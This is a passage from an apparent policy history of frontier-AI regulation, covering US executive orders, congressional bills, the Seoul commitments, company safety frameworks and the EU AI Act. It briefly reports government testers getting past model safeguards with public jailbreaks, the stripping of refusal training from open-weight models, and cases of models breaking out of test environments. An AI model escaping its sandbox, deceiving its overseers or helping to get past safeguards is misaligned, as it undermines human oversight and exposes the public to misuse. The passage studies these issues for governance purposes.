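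Red-teaming results were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. NIST had 270 days to produce it, so the order supplied an interim list of tests. Until the guidance existed, a company had to include the results of any red-teaming it had done on:

- whether the model makes it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
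- whether it can find software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
- whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it can replicate or spread itself.

These four subjects closely match four of the five red-teaming areas in the July commitments, omitting only bias and discrimination. The White House's agreement with the companies is therefore a likelier model for this part of the order than the white paper. The list is also narrower than the definition in section 3(k). A developer had to report its biological weapons tests, but did not have to report tests concerning chemical or nuclear weapons until NIST's guidance arrived. The interim list also has no test for deception of human overseers, one of the three example dangers in the definition.

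The phrase "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" limits the duty further, because it requires a company to report results it already has but not to run any tests. A developer that never checked whether its model could help with biological weapons would have had nothing to report on the subject, while a more careful competitor that checked and found a risk would have had to tell the government.

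Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though a real training run would take longer because no cluster works at its theoretical maximum. A list of clusters lets officials check whether everyone with the equipment to train a reportable model is reporting.

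Compute thresholds determined which companies had to report. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to apply thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 operations until those conditions were defined. A company can calculate compute before training starts, but compute does not necessarily show whether a model is dangerous. In practice, the interim duty covered harmless models above 10^26 operations but not models below that threshold that could design a weapon. The careful language about modification and safeguards therefore had little effect on which companies reported in the order's first months.

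The order does little to address later changes to a model. One of its opening principles is that AI systems should be "resilient against misuse or dangerous modifications", but section 4.2 does not require the original developer to track what others do with its model. Removing the refusal training from an open-weight model would have taken far too little compute to reach the interim threshold. Biden asked the Commerce Department to study open weights in general.

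Section 4.2 also gave the government no power to delay a release, attach conditions to it or forbid it. The Secretary of Commerce could only require information, and the order did not require a company to file its test results a certain number of days before release. As under the July commitments, a developer could have released a model that it knew would help bioterrorists. Under the order, however, officials would have known too, and could have put pressure on the company or looked for another law that applied. Biden left restrictions for later, telling the Department of Homeland Security in Section 4.4 to recommend, within 180 days, how the government might regulate the training, deployment, publication or use of models that pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

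### Fifteen months of implementation

At the end of January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. No publicly known model had then passed the main threshold of 10^26 operations, so the first reports could have contained few, if any, test results for finished models above it. They more likely covered planned training runs, security and computing clusters. The government did not publish the reports, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough they were or whether any official acted on them.

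NIST created the US AI Safety Institute to carry out much of its work under the order. On 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline, NIST published a final guide to managing the risks of generative AI, and the institute issued draft guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. The draft advised developers to estimate before training how people might misuse a model, to measure the risk, and to deploy the model only once they had the risk under control. All of this guidance was voluntary. The institute revised the draft in January 2025 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

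In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule. Each quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about security and test results. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies at first. It took public comments until October but never issued a final rule, so the order's interim conditions were the only ones that applied.

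The most informative tests came from voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not require anyone to publish test results and did not include every frontier developer, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

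The institute nevertheless published two sets of results that autumn, both produced with its British counterpart. In November it reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December on OpenAI's o1. o1 solved 45 per cent of a set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. For the Claude report, the American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, and in most cases the model gave answers that its built-in safeguards should have prevented.

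That result supports the final sentence of section 3(k) better than any evidence the drafters had in 2023. Government testers with early access used publicly available methods to get past the safeguards of a developer known for its attention to safety. They were testing the protections built into the model, though, and Anthropic could add filters and account monitoring around it. The result also did not mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could help someone cause a catastrophe. Both reports appeared after the companies had released the models, so the testers made any contribution to the release decisions in private.

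### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Republican lawmakers and free-market policy groups objected to the legal basis from the start. They argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to increase the supply of goods the country needs for its defence, and that Biden was using it to supervise the safety of a commercial product when there was no war or shortage. A House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI" in March 2024, and the Republican Party promised in its platform that summer to repeal the order. Some critics feared that the reports would be a first step towards licensing, and others worried about what would happen to trade secrets once the government had collected them.

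The order's defenders replied that it restricted nobody. The Act's power to collect information does not depend on an emergency, and the Commerce Department had used it for decades to survey industries the armed forces rely on. The Act's definition of national defence also includes protecting critical infrastructure. The Biden administration evidently had these points in mind when it said the reports were meant "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which describes the government as a customer checking on its supplies. The Act's confidentiality provisions partly address the worry about trade secrets, but they also make the reports useless to the public.

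The defenders had the stronger case on the narrow question of whether the government could survey a few AI companies about products that its own agencies and contractors use. It is less clear that Congress in 1950 authorised a permanent system of quarterly reports on what a terrorist might do with a chatbot. No court decided the matter before the order was revoked. Even a complete victory in court would have secured only the reports, because the Act's survey power does not allow the government to keep a model off the market once it learns that the model is dangerous.

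### The revocation and Trump's order of June 2026

Trump revoked the order with Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled many of Biden's other directives. This ended the legal duty to report and left the proposed quarterly reporting rule with nothing to implement. The AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the order. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and increased its focus on national security and competition with other countries.

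CAISI continued to test safeguards, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The gap suggests that developers can, with effort, make their models much harder to jailbreak, although fine-tuning can still remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

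On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to determine whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to let the government examine such models for 30 days before giving them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

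Biden's order was compulsory and covered biological weapons and loss of control as well as cyberattacks, but it gave officials only what companies reported in writing. Trump's order gives officials access to the model itself, which can teach them far more about how it behaves when someone attacks its safeguards, but companies can decline. The Congressional Research Service lists voluntary participation as one of three possible gaps in Trump's order, along with criteria that might cover too few models and a review that might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about powerful models in federal systems gives hackers a reason to attack those systems. It sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as making a model act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattack.

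Companies had to wait until the beginning of August for the details. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finalised the framework and would discuss it with industry the next day. The official did not describe its contents. Classifying the cyber tests is understandable, because a published test would show attackers what to look for and developers what to train for. Secrecy about the rest of the framework is harder to defend, since outsiders need to know at least what a company agrees to when it takes part.

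By July 2026 the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, though neither order gave it the power to do so. The requirement could work only because Anthropic hosted the model itself. The Congressional Research Service mentions the episode in one sentence, as an example of the administration's other approaches, and does not identify the legal authority behind it. The service suggests that Congress consider how such action affects companies' willingness to cooperate. A company might well hesitate to volunteer a model for a 30-day review if other officials can have it withdrawn.

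### The bills before Congress

The White House accord of September 2026 added outside auditors but still relied on voluntary promises. Members of Congress had already begun drafting binding rules, and several of their proposals include the power to stop a release, which Biden's order lacked.

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors, two from each party. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, but the total includes "any subsequent substantial modification", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). This closes a gap in the interim rule of 2023. Under the bill, someone who takes a large open-weight model and trains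 it past the threshold has the duties of a frontier developer. Modifications that take little compute, such as fine-tuning a model to stop refusing, would add almost nothing to the total.

The heavier duties in the July bill depend on how much a developer and its affiliates have spent on AI over the previous 36 months. The bill's threshold for catastrophic risk is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident, according to the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Shevlane and colleagues used "extreme risks" for harms hundreds of times larger, so the bill would apply to accidents well short of a global disaster.

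A second bill introduced that day, the AI Kill Switch Act by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, addresses control after release. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Anderljung and colleagues recommended much the same ability in 2023.

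Senators from both parties tried to write their own bill. Their September draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections.

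State law has been one of the main points of contention. Companies prefer a single national rule, and supporters of strict state laws fear that Congress will replace those laws with something weaker. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July version of the FRONTIER Act overrode state rules only on the catastrophic risks it regulated itself, a retreat from an earlier draft. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, still praised its uniform standards in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though the two are still talking.

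By 4 December there were three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that plainly welcomes them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
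|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Form in early December | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft | Revised version of the July bill |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
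| Condition for release | Government approval of each advanced model | Government safety standards, with power to block a model that fails to meet them or is too dangerous | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models |
| Republican sponsor | None | Maloy | None |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues reserved for the highest-risk activities. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice, which suggests that there were signs of an informal veto besides the suspension of Anthropic's model. A statute would at least require the government to state its grounds and give companies a procedure for contesting a refusal.

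The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally, as well as before public release. Testing before internal use fits the recent cases of models breaking out of test environments, which Jacobs mentioned in a statement when the sponsors published their outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Violations would bring civil penalties, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

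The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require a specified level of human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, its sponsors present it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

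None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in the first days of January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump could still veto the bills. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, routine government testing before release would not begin until mid-2028.

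## The international commitments, from Hiroshima to Seoul

On 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the leaders of the G7 countries welcomed a code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. Within seven months, 16 companies went further at a summit in Seoul and promised not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit chosen in advance. The July 2023 commitments to the White House contain no such promise. Several leading companies have since loosened the rules they wrote to carry out the Seoul promise.

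### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* came out of talks that Japan began during its presidency of the group. The first of its 11 actions is to find and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Under this action, developers should use independent testers as well as their own staff, at several checkpoints and "in particular before deployment". The second action is to monitor systems after release for weaknesses, incidents and misuse, and to deal with any that are found.

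Much of the G7 code's list of risks came from Washington. The list covers all five red-teaming areas in the July commitments and keeps the proviso about cyber abilities that help defenders. The G7 added some dangers of its own, such as models that train other models and accidents that set off a chain reaction across a whole city. Inflection AI, which had signed the July commitments, praised the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* for extending them beyond the United States.

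The code comes closest to limiting release in a general statement that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". It does not define a substantial risk or specify who should judge one. The G7 offered the code as voluntary guidance while governments worked on more lasting rules, and promised to develop ways to monitor compliance.

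### Testing at Bletchley Park

Two days later the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They affirmed that developers of unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing, partly because the abilities of such systems are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This is close to what Anderljung and colleagues had called the unexpected capabilities problem. The declaration does not address what should happen when a test goes badly.

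On the second day a smaller group, without China, discussed who should do the testing. It consisted of ten countries, the European Union and the leaders of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session, governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after deployment, and planned to share the results with other countries where developers would deploy the models. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to be ready to assess the models due in 2024.

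The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving judgements about safety "solely with the companies". Testing was no longer left solely to the companies, but the decision to release a model still was. In the chair's statement, no company committed to handing over a model, waiting for the test results or acting on them. When the British and American institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI a year later, the companies still decided what to do with the findings.

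### What the companies promised at Seoul

Before Bletchley, the British government had also encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Anthropic had released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's basic principle as the if-then commitment. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the weights. If it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar policies.

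The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, spread this approach to much of the industry. Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia joined later.

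The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework that would work as follows:

1. The company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explains how it chose them, and gives examples of intolerable situations.
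3. It describes the safeguards and security measures that will keep risks within those thresholds.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.

If no safeguards can achieve that, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also reaffirmed a list of existing good practices, which covers the subjects of the eight July 2023 commitments in the same order. The important addition at Seoul was therefore a link between assessment and release. A company would now break its commitment if it found a danger that its own framework classed as intolerable and released the model anyway.

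That proviso matters a lot because each company writes its own framework. The company sets the threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", chooses the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Two companies with identical models could therefore reach opposite decisions and both keep the promise. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have left the companies less freedom, but the companies did not have to wait for them.

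Under the Seoul text, companies may also count their safeguards when they assess risk. Executive Order 14110 had classed a model by what it could do if its safeguards failed, whereas the Seoul signatories measure the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Without some such allowance, no highly capable model could be released, but it makes the commitment only as reliable as the company's estimate of how well its refusal training and filters will hold. Companies should consider "foreseeable use and misuse", which ought to include somebody stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model, but the text refers only to protecting unreleased weights and does not assign responsibility for modified copies.

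Finally, the signatories kept the right to change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", as long as they publish their reasons. This clause applies to every numbered paragraph, including the one about not releasing a model.

### Who published a framework, and what reviewers found

The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025, though the Seoul text sets no penalty for missing the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed 12 published frameworks from 20 signatories early that year. Ten came from the original 16 signatories, although xAI had produced only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other six of the original 16 had published nothing and are also missing from a later version of the list: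 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. Meta received 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18.

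These marks are low partly because the researchers deliberately set a high standard. They also read only the frameworks, so a company with careful practices but a thin document would score badly. The researchers work for SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company that placed third. Still, a company that copied the best provision in any rival's framework on each criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall.

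The promise to stop was among the weaker parts. No company scored more than 50 per cent for a clear policy of halting development when its safeguards fell short:

- OpenAI committed to halting development at its critical risk level but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.
- Meta's threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which seems to exclude a danger that a competitor's model already poses.
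- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The signatories had agreed at Seoul that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, and none showed that its safeguards were sufficient for its own thresholds. The frameworks were more precise about security against theft, for which the best score was 74 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for safeguards against misuse. The researchers suggest that security teams can borrow established methods from elsewhere, while people working on deployment safety have no equivalent.

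### How companies revised their conditions for release

Four of the best-known developers rewrote their frameworks between April 2025 and February 2026.

| Company | Earlier rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model above "medium" risk | Possible release of a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and of a "critical risk" model if a rival has released a similar one |
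| xAI, August 2025 | Specific capability thresholds and outside testing of safeguards, in a draft | Neither of these commitments |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No provision for comparing risks with competitors' | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can help justify deployment |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A pause if required safeguards are not ready | No commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do |

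OpenAI's change, reported by Fortune (2025), is smaller than it looks for high-risk models, because the old limit already applied to the risk left after safeguards. The exception for a rival's release does loosen the rules. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasive ability, in which its recent models had already reached medium risk, and added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their capabilities. OpenAI would now address political persuasion after release, through its terms of service and by monitoring users, instead of testing for it beforehand.

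OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it aimed to focus more sharply on the most important risks and strengthen the requirements for reducing them. An outside assessment, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but not much of a commitment, because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. If they are right, both companies neglected the one condition that the Seoul text attaches to revisions. The change at xAI also came at an awkward time. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber abilities, and the final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. The researchers caution that a company can weaken its public wording without changing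 what it does internally.

Anthropic reported that the policy had worked in some respects, pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025. But it had found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

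Anthropic's other reasons were external. Governments had done less than it had hoped. One company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for more capable models, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

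The current policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help with entirely new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-funded teams could not misuse them. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It expects to meet its recommendations for more familiar weapons, but even there it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

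Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay defending the company, argued that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The older text supports this, since it let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor had already created the same danger. This is a better answer to the charge of bad faith than to the practical objection that such a promise offers little protection when people most need it. Competition is the main reason a company would be tempted to release a model too early, and it is also what allows the promise to lapse.

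Frameworks now have some legal force. Developers can use them to show compliance with the EU's Code of Practice, and California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. Fines make a developer's written commitments more credible, but they also give it a reason to commit to less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit both the Code and SB 53.

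In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, even if its policy did not require a pause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps. He wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

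## The EU AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act is the only instrument from 2023 and 2024 that still imposes binding duties on developers of frontier models. Since August 2025, a developer that releases a new frontier model in Europe has had to test it for serious dangers, reduce those it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that fail to meet these duties and to have a model taken off the European market. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained none of these rules, and in November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules on models out of the law.

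### From regulating uses to regulating models

The April 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Before selling a system for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, a company would have had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Most other systems would have had light duties or none. Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended much the same approach to the US Senate two years later.

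General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they have no single intended purpose. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on another company's language model would have been responsible for the whole tool, although it could not retrain the model or examine its training data. Using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack was not among the purposes on the Commission's list. Smuha's introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* connects the later addition of general-purpose models with the rapid spread of generative AI.

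The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, had already started work on general-purpose AI. It agreed on its version of the law on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council still saw the use of a system as the source of the danger. Its text would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that customers might put to a high-risk use, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. A provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name) could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse.

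Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, according to the chronology by European Sources Online, and went much further. It wanted duties for the developer of every "foundation model", whatever the model's size and even if the developer gave it away. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, test the model extensively and involve independent experts. A university developing a modest language model would have had many of the same duties as OpenAI had for GPT-4. A month after Parliament adopted this position, Anderljung and colleagues published their white paper, which proposed similar tests but only for the most capable models.

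### The dispute of November 2023

By October the negotiators were converging on a scheme with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. This emerging agreement broke down at a meeting on 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for the models themselves and Parliament's officials walked out.

In a joint paper later that month, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. The codes could follow the principles the G7 had just agreed in the Hiroshima process. Companies would face no penalties at first, but the EU could add some later if companies broke the codes.

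The governments argued that the law should keep to its original plan because the danger lay in applications of AI rather than in the technology. They also objected to legislating untested norms while the technology was changing so quickly. Their underlying worry was that Europe's few developers of large models, particularly Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, could less easily afford compliance than their American rivals. Mistral lobbied against the rules with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company.

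Parliament's negotiators replied that only a model's developer can examine it properly and retrain it. They argued that if the law put no duties on developers, thousands of European firms that build products on these models would be liable for faults they could not find or fix. They also doubted that a code without penalties would restrain the largest companies.

The three governments were right that nobody had well-tested standards for evaluating models, which is partly why the final Act leaves many details to a code. Their case for regulating applications rather than models was weaker, because such rules offer little protection against an anonymous user whose request looks ordinary. Companies' patchy record on the White House commitments also suggests that codes without penalties would have achieved less than the governments hoped.

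The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December after three days of talks. It imposed documentation and copyright duties on companies providing general-purpose models, and further safety duties on those whose models posed "systemic risk". It kept the codes as a way for companies to show they were meeting these duties. President Macron complained two days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, but the member states endorsed the text unanimously in February 2024. It became law that summer.

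### Which models count as having systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because the model could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time or from other models with an equivalent impact.

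One of the two ways a model can enter the category is by having high-impact capabilities. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, a model is presumed to have them if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the main threshold in Executive Order 14110. Recital 111 counts all computation meant to improve the model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it.

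The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or an indication of it such as cost or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, with biological sequences as one example;
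- its performance on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk if it is unusually capable for its training compute, which was not possible under the interim reporting rule in Biden's order. But it can designate only general-purpose models, so the specialised chemistry tool that worried researchers at the Center for a New American Security in 2023 would still be outside these rules.

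The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will do so. The developer may argue that its model does not belong in the category. The argument the FAQ describes is that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. Good filters and refusal training do not make a model less capable, so a developer would have difficulty using them to escape classification. Biden's order had a similar effect.

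The Act exempts developers of free, open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk. Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the same duties as developers of hosted ones.

### The four duties and the reasons for them

Article 55 adds four duties for these models. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which it must document;
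- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- record serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

The reasons for these duties are in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Recitals help courts interpret the law but create no duties. Much of the reasoning in Recitals 110 to 115 is the same as the white paper's, though they don't cite it or mention the deployment safety problem by name.

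According to recital 110, systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model". They depend partly on how the developer releases the model, what tools it can use, and "the potential to remove guardrails". The drafters recognised that a model's safeguards may not last. The recital's list of dangers, which it attributes to "international approaches", follows the G7's Hiroshima code almost item by item. The G7 had drawn on the White House commitments, which therefore helped to shape the preamble of a binding European law.

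Recital 112 explains why the Commission wants to know about a model early. Developers allocate computing power well in advance, so they can tell before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. Early notice is especially important if they plan to publish the weights, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues had made a similar point about open release. Under Recital 113, the Commission can also designate models whose importance becomes clear only later.

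Recital 114 says developers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", with internal or independent external testing as appropriate. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time, for example as a download or through a developer's servers. Developers should also keep assessing and mitigating risks afterwards, monitor the model on the market and cooperate with companies that build on it. Recital 115 provides for a serious incident that happens "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks". It also lists circumvention of safety measures, alongside leaks and theft, as a threat that security should address.

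Article 55 requires the developer to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk but does not set a level of risk at which the developer must withhold a model. The developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, but the Commission can intervene afterwards if it finds that the developer has not done enough.

### The steps in the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted a code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter covers only those with systemic risk. Markus Anderljung, the first author of "Frontier AI Regulation", was one of the vice-chairs for the safety chapter. His role connects the white paper to a policy instrument more directly than the shared wording in Biden's order does. It does not show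 that his views prevailed, since several other chairs and vice-chairs shared responsibility for the chapter and companies pressed for changes to successive drafts.

| Stage | What a signatory does |
|---|---|
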